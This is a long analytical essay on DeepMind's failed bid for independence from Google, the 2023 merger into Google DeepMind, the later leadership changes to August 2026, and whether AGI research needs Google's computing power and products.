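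The council had turned down business. In 2018 it backed a proposal from Google's cloud division not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. After several years of work, it approved a much narrower tool for recognising celebrities. In 2021 it considered large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It ruled that research on them could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch one without a full review under its AI principles.

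These were real decisions, and a committee of executives can make them faster and with better information than a group of retired politicians. But every member worked for Google, although the founders had wanted outsiders, and the public learned of the council's rulings only when Google chose to describe them. Google could also give up general facial recognition in 2018 without serious harm to its business, so that decision didn't show how the council would act if a refusal threatened search.

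DeepMind's staff had another reason for doubt when they learned that Google's own executives would review their work, because they had just watched a public fight over how Google treated internal critics. Olson told Hendrix that Google had fired two of its ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, a few months after they wrote an early warning about large language models. Google's progress update says only that "a prominent researcher left Google" and that the company then revised its process for reviewing research.

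### What each side could threaten

Google held most of the formal power. It was DeepMind's sole shareholder, funded its work, and owned its code and trained systems. It also had some control over when the founders could leave with their money, because they and their early employees had to wait for part of their earnings from the sale under an earn-out. Hodson wrote in 2019 that the payout date was approaching, but a source close to the company told him that Alphabet had pushed it back by two years for the founders. If that is right, the new date fell around 2021, when the talks ended. This may be a coincidence, and Hodson thought that Hassabis cared about money only as a means to his work, but resigning before that date would still have cost the founders a lot of money.

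DeepMind's main strength was its people. Hodson found that many of them felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and that Google would rather have them work at arm's length than lose them to Facebook or Apple. The laboratory also brought Google good publicity when critics were accusing the company of invading privacy and spreading fake news. Besides AlphaGo, DeepMind had built software that could find signs of eye disease in scans, and an early version of AlphaFold had beaten its competitors.

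The founders' two other advantages were weaker than they seemed. The Review Agreement gave them no obvious way to stop Google from doing anything before AGI existed. Page was sympathetic, and had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. If he believed that, he might well give Hassabis years of freedom and money, but he had little reason to let the laboratory go for good.

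The only threat left was to walk out, which would have required Hassabis to resign, persuade several hundred people to join him, and rebuild their systems without the code. Google could have spoiled the plan by offering large raises to the fifty researchers who mattered most. Each researcher would have had to decide without knowing how many others were leaving, and a new laboratory with only a third of the team would have been much less attractive than one with all of it. Even if everyone had left, Google would still have had Google Brain.

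Money was less of an obstacle than one might expect. Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered DeepMind's 2017 costs for a little over two years. The full $5 billion in pledges would have lasted much longer, although DeepMind's annual loss rose by about 70 per cent between 2017 and 2019. If DeepMind had left at the beginning of 2018 with $5 billion and its losses had kept rising at that rate, it would have run out of money in early 2023, or somewhat sooner without the payments it received from Alphabet. By then ChatGPT had made investors eager to put money into AI, but the founders could not have known that this would happen, and they had only pledges, which investors might not have honoured. Some people at DeepMind may not have been thinking that far ahead. A former executive told Olson that some managers said they would not need to raise money for much longer, because AGI would abolish the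 economy.

The bigger problem was that Hassabis did not want to lose time. Starting again would have set him back by a year or more while OpenAI and Google Brain carried on. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Even people who think this unfair would probably agree that he badly wanted to reach AGI first, and Google's executives knew him well enough to see that. Hodson, writing during the talks, also thought he was unlikely to leave.

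Hardly anyone else left either. Hodson counted three AI engineers who had left since the start of 2019, and a well-known security engineer, Ben Laurie, who had returned to Google. When one of the three founders left DeepMind, he also went to Google.

Still, the threat of a walk-out gave DeepMind some leverage. Google kept negotiating for years with a company it could easily have reorganised, and it mostly left DeepMind's research alone. Google had more to lose by upsetting the researchers than it had to gain by interfering, so their loyalty was enough to protect the autonomy they already had. Legal independence was a much larger request, because Google would have had to accept the certain loss of DeepMind to avoid a walk-out that might never happen.

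### Why the deal failed

In Mallaby's account, Google made the first offer in the negotiations over DeepMind's independence, and the two sides got as far as a term sheet in 2016 and again in 2018. Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were arranging money to leave the group altogether. A good explanation of why the talks failed has to account for Google's willingness to agree as well as its eventual refusal.

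The refusal is easier to explain, because DeepMind became harder to give up as AI became more important to Google's business. This explanation fits what Porat and other executives reportedly said at the time. It also fits the order of events quite well, with an offer in 2015, objections from Pichai in 2016 after AlphaGo's victory, and closer control by 2021. It does not explain why Google signed in 2018, when its leaders already knew how much AI mattered.

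Google's executives may have disagreed with one another about the deal, with those in favour prevailing for a few months. That would also explain how Giannandrea's departure could have made such a difference. This account is at least as likely as the cynical one, in which Google signed a non-binding term sheet to give researchers who expected independence soon a reason to stay. Nobody has produced evidence that Google signed in bad faith.

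Page and Brin's lack of involvement while they were still in charge of Alphabet did more harm to the negotiations than Page's resignation. Olson partly blames the resignation, saying that Hassabis lost his link to the top of the company. But Page resigned three years after Pichai first objected, and more than a year after the 2018 agreement fell apart. He and Brin controlled most of Alphabet's votes throughout and could have overruled Pichai at any point, but they evidently did not care enough to do so.

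The founders also disagreed with each other. Hassabis and Suleyman differed over how to control a dangerous AI and, according to Olson, over research. Suleyman saw the promise of large language models a couple of years before ChatGPT, while Hassabis preferred to train AI on games. Such disagreements may help explain why the guidelines for the new company were so vague. They explain the collapse of the talks less convincingly, since all three founders seem to have wanted independence and Google could have refused them even if they had got on well.

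Olson comes close to calling the outcome inevitable. She told Hendrix that DeepMind and OpenAI both ended up depending on large technology companies because building AI is so expensive, and that they might have kept proper oversight only in "a parallel universe." Mallaby's chronology suggests that chance may have played a larger part. The lawyers might have turned the 2018 term sheet into a contract if Giannandrea had stayed at Google for another six months or if Page had taken more interest.

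But a contract would not have removed Google's reasons for wanting DeepMind back. The founders' best chance was probably in 2015 or early 2016, when Google was offering a spin-out and had not yet seen what AlphaGo could do. Even then, Alphabet would have owned the new company and could have acted with little warning, as DeepMind Health's partner hospitals found in 2018.

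## How the 2023 merger moved decisions from DeepMind to Google

In 2022, a year after the talks ended, Hassabis still set DeepMind's research programme from London, and the company had smaller offices in Paris and Alberta. DeepMind, rather than Google, also controlled what its researchers published. In 2019 some of them complained to Hodson that a paper needed several layers of internal approval before they could submit it, because DeepMind worried about scaring the public with AGI.

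DeepMind had much less say over its work once Google wanted to turn it into a product, as the transfer of its health team to Google had shown. In *Scaling Streams with Google* (13 November 2018), Hassabis, Suleyman and King called the transfer a major milestone and wrote that Google's experience with products for billions of users had been one of their reasons for selling the company. The team would stay in London under Dominic King, a former surgeon, and DeepMind would continue basic research on medical questions.

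The transfer took another ten months. DeepMind (2019) said its partners had needed time to ask questions and decide whether to continue. It named three hospital trusts that would keep working with the Streams app, while Hodson had counted agreements with four hospitals in 2017, so one may have declined. Unlike the hospitals, DeepMind could not have refused the move, only argued against it with its owner.

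After that, DeepMind mostly did research and Google made the products. This suited both sides as long as the research looked nothing like a product. The search division did not need to weigh in on AlphaGo or AlphaFold, for example. Large language models are different, because a model that answers questions well is nearly a product by the time researchers finish training it. As these models became more important, what DeepMind should study next was increasingly a business decision for Google too.

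### The code red and the first joint work

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google feared for its search engine and declared a "code red", according to the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Pichai later denied declaring one, according to *Google is now the best at AI*, an online commentary that gives no details of the denial. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release, Google began to bring DeepMind closer.

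The first change was in Alphabet's accounts. Alphabet had been reporting DeepMind's costs under "Other Bets", even though it had refused to make DeepMind one of those bets. In February 2023 it announced that it would count them as corporate costs from that year on, because other parts of the group were using DeepMind's technology, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. The change gave no one new powers, but it suggests that Alphabet's finance department had stopped thinking of DeepMind as a speculative long-term investment.

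According to The Decoder, The Information reported in March that Google Brain and DeepMind were working together on a secret project called Gemini. Hassabis later told his staff that he had spent recent months coordinating with Pichai, Jeff Dean and James Manyika, another senior Google executive. The two laboratories were therefore already collaborating on their most important project when Google announced their merger.

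### The merger announcements

Google published two messages to staff on 20 April 2023. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would be chief executive of the combined unit. Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, reporting to Pichai. Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, including its work on privacy, quantum computing and responsible AI. Pichai did not say who Hassabis would report to, though it was presumably Pichai himself.

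The merger put Hassabis, who had led one of Google's two AI laboratories, in charge of both. Two people told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior researcher from Google's side, would report to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind since its early years.

In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) also described a new Scientific Board, led by Kavukcuoglu, that would oversee the unit's research progress and direction. Five people were to choose its members. Three of the five, Hassabis, Legg and Kavukcuoglu, came from DeepMind, a larger share than the founders had sought on the 3-3-3 board. But the Scientific Board dealt with research, everyone choosing its members worked for Google, and nothing in the announcement suggested that it could overrule Pichai.

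Pichai and Hassabis both promised that the merger would lead to more capable and safer AI, and argued that combining talent with Google's computing power would speed up progress. Pichai added that Hassabis's research would "help power the next generation of our products and services". Hassabis wrote that the work required greater speed and that the unit needed to "simplify the way we make decisions".

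That last aim was close to the opposite of what he had sought in Project Mario. The 3-3-3 board, the six trustees and the technology licence would all have slowed certain decisions by requiring agreement from someone outside Google. Neither message mentioned outside members or a committee that could hold back a system on safety grounds, though Google's own Advanced Technology Review Council may have kept that power.

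Hassabis did not get control of the products either. Eli Collins, a vice-president of product, joined his leadership team, but Google's search and advertising unit ran the chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. For the first eighteen months, another executive decided much of what the public saw of Hassabis's models. The Information later called it a mistake that Pichai had put Hassabis in charge of the research without giving him oversight of how Google rolled out the results.

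The merger may also have weakened the 2014 safeguards. It put two groups of staff under one management, while DeepMind's British company remained, with its own directors. According to Hodson, the Review Agreement covered AGI technology that DeepMind created. But researchers from both laboratories built Gemini, and the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, came from Google Research. If a later version of Gemini turned out to be AGI, Google could argue that it was not DeepMind's technology, or not only DeepMind's. Pichai and Hassabis did not say in April 2023 whether the agreement covers joint work.

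The merger's effect on Hassabis's bargaining power is less clear. Google now had no second laboratory to fall back on, so losing him would have hurt more. But he could no longer threaten to leave with a whole laboratory, because his researchers shared projects and managers with people who had never worked for DeepMind and had no particular reason to follow him.

### The consolidations of 2024 and 2025

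In April 2024 Google moved all its remaining model-building teams into Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that this would put the work that used the most computing power in one place and give Google's product divisions a single point of contact for models. Google Research kept computing systems, algorithms and applied science.

The merger gave Hassabis more staff and computing power, but it also made supplying Google's product divisions a large part of the laboratory's job. Because it now supplied search, YouTube and the cloud business, the laboratory couldn't easily decide to spend a year on something else.

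Google also moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, to be closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams had recently joined a central Trust and Safety group, which was spending more on testing. Safety staff who work beside the developers can fix problems early, but they answer to an executive who has to deliver the model on time. A central group can object more freely but may learn of problems late. Google used both arrangements, so Hassabis controlled part of the safety work on his models and executives elsewhere in Google controlled the rest.

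Pichai ended his note by telling employees that "this is a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". People who had gone to Aviemore in 2017 expecting to join an independent organisation now had to follow the same rules as everyone else at Google.

The Gemini app followed in October, when Pichai (2024) announced in *The AI opportunity* that its team would join Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The move was meant to get new models to users sooner and help the developers learn more quickly what worked. The teams that made Google's voice assistant for phones and home devices went to the hardware division instead, and search and advertising stayed separate under a new head, Nick Fox. Of all the changes after 2023, the Gemini app's move most clearly gave Hassabis a decision that other Google executives had been making. The app was also far more widely used than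 the one DeepMind had handed over in 2018, with more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, compared with a few hospitals for the earlier app.

In June 2025 Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's deputy and by then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, also became Google's first chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). In the new role he was a senior vice president and reported directly to Pichai rather than through Hassabis. His task was to build Gemini into Google's products, and he moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

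*Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) drew on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Four of them said some of DeepMind's leaders lost influence in the following months while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in deciding Gemini's direction. Even before he moved, he and not Hassabis had been the main contact for Google's cloud division, which brings in most of the company's AI revenue.

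Two of Cai's sources, though, said that Hassabis handed management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after starting the project in 2023. If they are right, he gave up daily control voluntarily, and Google later promoted the deputy who had it. He may have preferred science to running a product, but the handover weakened his bargaining position because Google could see that Gemini continued without him.

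Sergey Brin had influence too, although he had no executive title. He took much more interest in the race with OpenAI and Anthropic than he had in the spin-out, and in April 2026 he told hundreds of employees that the laboratory had to move faster. One source told Cai that Brin used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards areas such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. It is hard to say how often he succeeded, since official announcements rarely mention this kind of influence.

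### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, and Google did not name a new one. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. A Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the laboratory's major decisions.

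Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to concentrate on the big picture. He would advise Kavukcuoglu, work with Pichai on strategy for AGI, and spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. According to Cai, few people would report directly to Hassabis.

The chair of an ordinary company leads a board that can usually dismiss the chief executive. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a board for Google DeepMind, and they described Hassabis's role there as advisory. Hassabis may still be very influential, because Pichai needs his reputation and probably values his judgement. But if Kavukcuoglu and Pichai disagree with him about releasing a model, he has no publicly known formal way to stop them.

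At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move out of Google DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure. Cai does not name the teams. If they included lawyers or press officers, the move would make it harder for Google DeepMind to disagree with Google in public, because the lab would depend on Google for legal advice and publicity.

Google DeepMind and Google's cloud division had also been arguing over Google's own AI chips, which were in short supply. The cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension. If that means more chips for paying customers, some research will have to wait. The future of other research was also unclear. Dean and Oriol Vinyals, two of Gemini's technical leaders, left in the same reshuffle. Some of their staff had been unusually free to work on projects with no direct link to Gemini,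 and Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to those projects.

| Date | Who led | Reporting to | Decisions that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 to September 2019 | Hassabis, at DeepMind | Page, in practice | Health products, to Google |
| April 2023 | Hassabis, at Google DeepMind | Presumably Pichai | Google Brain's research, to Hassabis; DeepMind's research became part of Google's product plans |
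| April 2024 | Hassabis | Presumably Pichai | All model building and some safety work, to Google DeepMind |
| October 2024 | Hassabis | Presumably Pichai | The Gemini app, to Google DeepMind |
| June 2025 | Hassabis, with Kavukcuoglu as Google's chief AI architect | Kavukcuoglu to Pichai | Building Gemini into products, to Kavukcuoglu |
| August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu, with Hassabis as chair | Pichai | Final say on major decisions, to Kavukcuoglu; some nontechnical teams, to corporate Google |

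### Whether the laboratory lost its independence

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the August changes shifted power from London to Mountain View. They thought that losing Hassabis as chief executive without a replacement meant Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and said many colleagues were upset. Some employees wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave altogether.

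A Google spokesperson denied to Nolan that power was moving to Mountain View, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu also assured staff that their daily work would not change.

News outlets disagreed about how much the leadership change mattered. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called it the biggest upheaval among AI executives since OpenAI briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The Information thought it mattered little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day.

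The Information is probably right about the daily work, since a researcher training Gemini on 6 August had much the same managers and goals as the week before. But until then Hassabis could in principle have overruled Kavukcuoglu on the laboratory's affairs, and Pichai could not easily ignore a founder with a Nobel prize. Kavukcuoglu has been at the laboratory for most of its history and may defend its research as firmly as Hassabis. However, he owes both of his senior posts to Pichai, and he now has the job of catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

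Three engineers can't speak for the whole laboratory, and some of them may also have talked to Reuters. But their case doesn't depend much on their testimony, because Google itself announced the new reporting line and the lack of a chief executive. The spokesperson's point about London is true, but many people can work there while the person with the final say works in California. DeepMind's spokesperson had made much the same claim about research autonomy in 2021, when the laboratory still had a chief executive and its own nontechnical staff.

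Press reports up to early December 2026 show no further change in the laboratory's leadership. Google has apparently not named a new chief executive or a board for Hassabis to chair.

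## The argument that AGI needs Google's computing power and products

Between 2023 and 2026 the leaders of the merged laboratory explained in staff notes and interviews why it belonged inside Google. Their main reason was that AGI takes computing power and money on Google's scale, and that Google's products both pay for the research and improve it. This resource argument has four premises: AGI needs an enormous amount of computing power, only a company like Google can supply it, products help the research, and getting to AGI faster makes a good outcome more likely. Nobody at Google set the premises out like this, and it is possible to accept some of them without the rest. For example, DeepMind might have needed a great many computers but still have been able to rent them.

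### What the leaders said

Hassabis's April 2023 note to staff was mostly about pace. By creating Google DeepMind, he wrote, "I believe we can get to that future faster". He mentioned Google's computing power but did not write that DeepMind would fail to reach AGI on its own. He came closest when he wrote that the hard problems ahead required "greater speed", and he presented the merger as a way to achieve it.

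He went further that July in a podcast interview with Nilay Patel of The Verge, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*. He said the founders had sold to Google in 2014 because they could see that they would need far more computing power, and Google had the most computers in the world. The public's reaction to ChatGPT, he said, had confirmed that large language models were ready for use outside the laboratory. In his view, this called for a different approach to research and more attention to products, so the merger was the "obvious conclusion". He added that AI was entering an engineering phase that required huge resources, so even Google had to choose carefully which projects to back.

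Hassabis made his firmest claim in February 2026, when he said that Google had to combine its two laboratories because even it "didn't have enough compute to have two frontier projects under one house" (Fortune, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, 2026). In the same interview, he described DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google in softer terms, as a way to accelerate progress towards AGI. Pichai made a similar case that August, when Hassabis stepped aside. According to Axios, Pichai told staff that Google had amazing talent, world-class computing power and products that brought AI to more people than any other company's.

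Hassabis therefore claimed that Google had to pool its computers, but he mostly defended DeepMind's being part of Google in the first place by saying it made progress faster. If he was right, an independent DeepMind would have been slower, but independence might still have been workable.

### How much computing power AGI needs

Hassabis told Patel in 2023 that nobody knew whether existing methods would reach AGI with more computing power or would stall and need new breakthroughs, so he was less sure than the resource argument requires. He wanted to push as hard as possible on both scaling and new ideas, which suits a large, rich organisation. But if AGI needs a new idea, a smaller laboratory might find it.

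AlphaFold is the best example of how far DeepMind could get on ideas. In a talk at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the team had only about 150,000 known protein structures to learn from, and that most people thought the field was 10 or 20 years away from having enough data and the right methods. DeepMind solved the problem anyway, and by the summer of 2022, well before the merger, it had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins. Earlier that year it published Chinchilla, research on how to get more capability out of the same computing power, according to TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023).

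However, AlphaFold is a specialised system, and DeepMind built it after Google had bought the company. Hassabis told Fortune that one benefit of being part of Google was having the resources and time for deep scientific problems. AlphaFold is good evidence that DeepMind could do great science without merging with Google Brain, but weak evidence that it could have done so without Google's money.

The premise looks right for the general models that now lead the field. The race for AI computing has pushed the biggest technology companies to spend $2 trillion in two years, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Someone may still find a much cheaper route to AGI, but these companies' spending suggests they don't expect it.

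Hassabis's remark about two frontier projects is more specific, and it is probably the best argument for the merger. If each lab had trained its own giant model, they would have split Google's chips and might both have fallen behind. But the labs didn't need a single chief executive to share a project. They had started Gemini together before the merger, and Google, which owned both, could have kept pooling chips for it. The chip shortage was also partly Google's choice, because it sells computing power to cloud customers as well as supplying its own researchers.

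The separate laboratories had not obviously fallen behind in research, either. Hassabis told Patel that when ChatGPT came out, OpenAI, Anthropic and his own side all had language models with "roughly the same capabilities". He was surprised by how much the public wanted one. By his account, Google had missed a product more than a scientific advance, and a merger is a less obvious remedy for that.

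### Who else could have supplied it

Time wrote in the introduction to its 2025 interview with Hassabis that only a few technology giants have the infrastructure to create AGI, which gives Google "more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit". Google does have leverage as DeepMind's owner, but OpenAI and Anthropic reached the front of the field using other companies' computers and money without becoming subsidiaries. OpenAI received $1 billion from Microsoft before ChatGPT, Time reported, and by 2026 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had taken out a $40 billion loan to fund OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026).

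Google helps to pay for this alternative, since Alphabet owns shares in Anthropic. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese report on Alphabet's results, reports a $99 billion gain in the second quarter of 2026 on holdings that include Anthropic and SpaceX. Alphabet then lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter. Much of the gain may have come from SpaceX, but Alphabet evidently thinks it worthwhile to own part of a leading AI laboratory that it doesn't control.

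Google doesn't have enough computers of its own either, and in July 2026 it warned investors that it was making up the shortage by renting more expensive capacity from other cloud companies, according to S&P Global (2026). An independent DeepMind could presumably have rented capacity too, although as a smaller customer it would have had less bargaining power.

Renting computing power is also risky for a laboratory. A supplier can raise its prices or serve other customers first, and investors who put in tens of billions of dollars will want a say in how the laboratory makes money. OpenAI and Anthropic face these risks. But a laboratory can use several suppliers, and a supplier doesn't normally choose its customer's chief executive, whereas Google chose who would run Google DeepMind.

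The founders wanted DeepMind to be a company limited by guarantee, which cannot sell shares, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on selling stakes to investors. The resource argument is therefore strong against the founders' plan to leave Google with $5 billion in pledges and no shareholders, but much weaker against an independent DeepMind that could have raised more money from investors every year or two, perhaps through a subsidiary.

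### What $15 billion would have bought

Under the plan to split DeepMind, Google would have paid the research company $15 billion over ten years. That was a lot compared with DeepMind's costs during the negotiations, but very little compared with what Alphabet now invests in buildings, chips and other equipment.

| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's loss in 2019 | £477 million, about $660 million | DeepMind, after payments from other Alphabet companies |
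| Google's offer | $1.5 billion a year on average | The proposed research company |
| Alphabet's investment in 2025 | $91.4 billion | All of Alphabet |
| Alphabet's planned investment in 2026 | About $200 billion | All of Alphabet |
| Alphabet's expected investment in 2027 | $300 billion | All of Alphabet |

The 2025 figure comes from The Next Web, and the 2026 and 2027 figures come from Gerut. Reports from summer 2026 often give $190 billion for that year, but Alphabet raised its forecast in July.

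At the 2026 rate, Alphabet would spend the whole ten-year offer in about four weeks. The comparison is unfair, because the $200 billion pays for search, YouTube, cloud customers and everything else Google runs, as well as Gemini. S&P Global reported that about 60 per cent of it would go on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment. This equipment lasts for years, whereas DeepMind's loss was the cost of a single year's work. Alphabet has apparently not published the laboratory's share, but even a tenth would be $20 billion in one year, more than Google had offered DeepMind over ten years.

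DeepMind's loss grew by about 26 per cent a year between 2017 and 2019. At that rate, in 2023, the year of the merger, it would have exceeded Google's average annual payment of $1.5 billion. If Google had paid all $15 billion at the start of 2019, DeepMind would have run out of money in 2027.

DeepMind's British filings show operating expenses of more than $9.6 billion for the five years to 2024, or about $1.9 billion a year. Google's offer would have covered nearly four fifths of that. The filings may not include the cost of all the computing power that Google supplied.

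The money would probably have kept the DeepMind that made AlphaFold going well into the 2020s, but it would not have paid for a laboratory that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, at least not for long. To compete, an independent DeepMind would have needed more money, most likely from Google, which could then have asked for some of its control back.

The resource argument is strongest here, but it still depends on DeepMind wanting to build the largest general models. A laboratory content to produce more systems like AlphaFold could have done a great deal of good with $1.5 billion a year, though it would probably have had to give up Hassabis's ambition of being first to reach AGI.

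### Paying for research with products

Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind was unlike Alphabet's other bets, which had to build a business outside Google. He said that becoming an independent business "was never the goal or the remit for us". This is hard to reconcile with Project Mario. DeepMind's founders had collected pledges to leave Google and looked for income from advertising, hospitals and financial trading. Only two years earlier, Hassabis had told his staff that the attempt to become independent was over.

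Hassabis's sentence may be true as he meant it. He was comparing DeepMind with companies like Waymo, which have to find paying customers, and the founders never wanted DeepMind to be a business in that sense. They wanted an independent institution, with income as a way to protect it. The word "remit" also fits, since Alphabet doesn't seem to have asked DeepMind to find customers elsewhere. Hassabis may also not have been free to discuss the talks. A few months earlier he had told TIME that he could not confirm whether the original ethics board existed because it was "all confidential". But somebody who heard the sentence without knowing the history would wrongly conclude that DeepMind had been content to depend on Google.

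He has made a better case for products elsewhere. He told Fortune that developing AlphaFold cost a lot of money and that giving such things away for free "requires us to be successful also on the commercial side". At Stanford he praised Google's executives for agreeing at once to release AlphaFold's predictions, which might have been worth billions of dollars, and said that not every company would have done so. An independent DeepMind short of cash might well have charged drug companies for the predictions.

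Google's products bring in a great deal of money. Search alone had revenue of $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The quarterly figures in Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, add up to about $127 billion in cash generated by Alphabet's businesses in the first nine months of the year, and about $132 billion in investment. The businesses covered about 96 per cent of that investment, which few other companies could manage.

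But the gap between what Alphabet invests and the cash it generates is growing. In the third quarter it invested 121 per cent of that cash. It borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Gerut reports that the company had already announced $84.8 billion of share sales in June. Alphabet now raises money from outside investors much as its independent rivals do, though from a far stronger position. If it keeps doing so, the claim that products pay for the research will become less true each year.

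### Whether products improve the research

Hassabis also argued that products make the research better. He told Patel that a useful assistant and an AGI both have to plan, remember and reason, so working on one helps with the other. Products also put a system in front of millions of people every day, which he called the best test of any theory. The Gemini app now has a billion users, according to Xinhua, so Google DeepMind gets far more feedback from users than a research laboratory without products could.

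However, products also influence which problems researchers work on. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, a DeepMind employee who had worked on training models said Google didn't prioritize agentic coding, in which an AI system writes and tests software largely by itself, because it was racing to defend search from ChatGPT. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that by August 2026 Google's models were about six months behind the best at coding, the task that now uses the most computing power.

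Hassabis had given Time a different explanation in 2025. He said that Anthropic concentrated mostly on coding, while his laboratory had been doing "more science things". Both explanations may be partly right. The employee's account does more to weaken the argument that AGI needs Google's resources, because models that write good software can help to build their successors and so advance work on AGI. If defending search kept researchers from working on coding, then Google's main business took the laboratory's time away from AGI, the work Hassabis most wanted to do.

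### Gemini's record against its rivals

If belonging to Google is a decisive advantage, Gemini's results should reflect it. Hassabis told Fortune that Google needed a year to 18 months to rebuild its systems so that new models could quickly reach search, YouTube and its other products. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, then put Google in the lead. According to The Next Web, OpenAI reportedly responded with urgent measures. Fortune's interviewer called this a "code red", the term Google had used after ChatGPT's release. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares rose by about 65 per cent in 2025.

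Google lost its lead within months. Axios reported that by the summer of 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next large model, was months late, while OpenAI and Anthropic released models that advanced the field. "We're behind," one Google DeepMind employee told Axios. Google denied that poor morale had hurt its models and pointed to demand for its smaller Flash models, released in July, which were cheaper to run but did not match the best. Google released Gemini 4 by October, and it is now one of the strongest public models, alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

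Axios is right that leads in this field are short, so the merger shouldn't be judged by who was ahead in a particular month. By that test, it had worked in December 2025 but not the following July. The whole period is a slightly better guide. After the merger, Google went from having no answer to ChatGPT to being one of three leading laboratories, and pooling its people and chips probably helped. Google might have done worse with two separate laboratories, but there is no way to test this.

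However, two companies that depend on partners for much of their computing overtook Google, although Albergotti still thought Google's computing power gave it perhaps the best position in consumer AI. Their success counts against the idea that a laboratory has to belong to a company like Google to reach the frontier, and I don't see how a shortage of resources at Google alone could explain it.

### Speed and caution

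In an interview that TIME published in January 2023, Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and asked his competitors to be more careful. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. The interview took place in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, as TIME later explained. By early February 2023 DeepMind was already working on a competitor to ChatGPT, according to *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023). In April Hassabis told his staff that they needed greater speed.

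Hassabis apparently saw no conflict between speed and caution. In October 2023, six months after the merger, he warned an audience in Toronto against the Silicon Valley habit of breaking things and fixing them afterwards, according to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023). On this reading, he objected to carelessness, and a laboratory can make decisions and train models faster and still be careful about what it releases. DeepMind had held back its chatbot, Sparrow, to work on features such as citing its sources. ChatGPT had also changed the situation considerably, which was a reasonable ground for changing plans.

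By 2026, Hassabis's idea of speed included releasing models to the public quickly as well as building them quickly, though he had warned about quick releases in 2022. He told Fortune that he was very proud of "getting the shipping culture going", and he said in a podcast reported by The Next Web that the laboratory had needed to "ship things really quickly". He still spoke of calculated risks and scientific rigour.

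This reasoning predated the merger. Before DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022, its internal ethics board discussed whether the research might help less scrupulous companies release more powerful systems. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because, as Hassabis told TIME, "we weren't the only people to know". Holding back seems to achieve little if others will go ahead regardless, but every laboratory can use this argument to justify going ahead itself.

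Hassabis doesn't seem to believe that faster AI progress is better in itself. Shortages of memory chips and other parts were slowing AI down in early 2026, and he said this "may be a good thing", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. At Stanford that May, he said he would ideally have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory run jointly by many countries. The best researchers would have checked each step, and AGI might have arrived ten years later. In the meantime, specialised systems like AlphaFold could have delivered many of the benefits.

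He called the actual situation a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, no matter what the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had been careful. So his case for speed depends on there already being a race. He would apparently have accepted a ten-year delay if everyone else had waited too.

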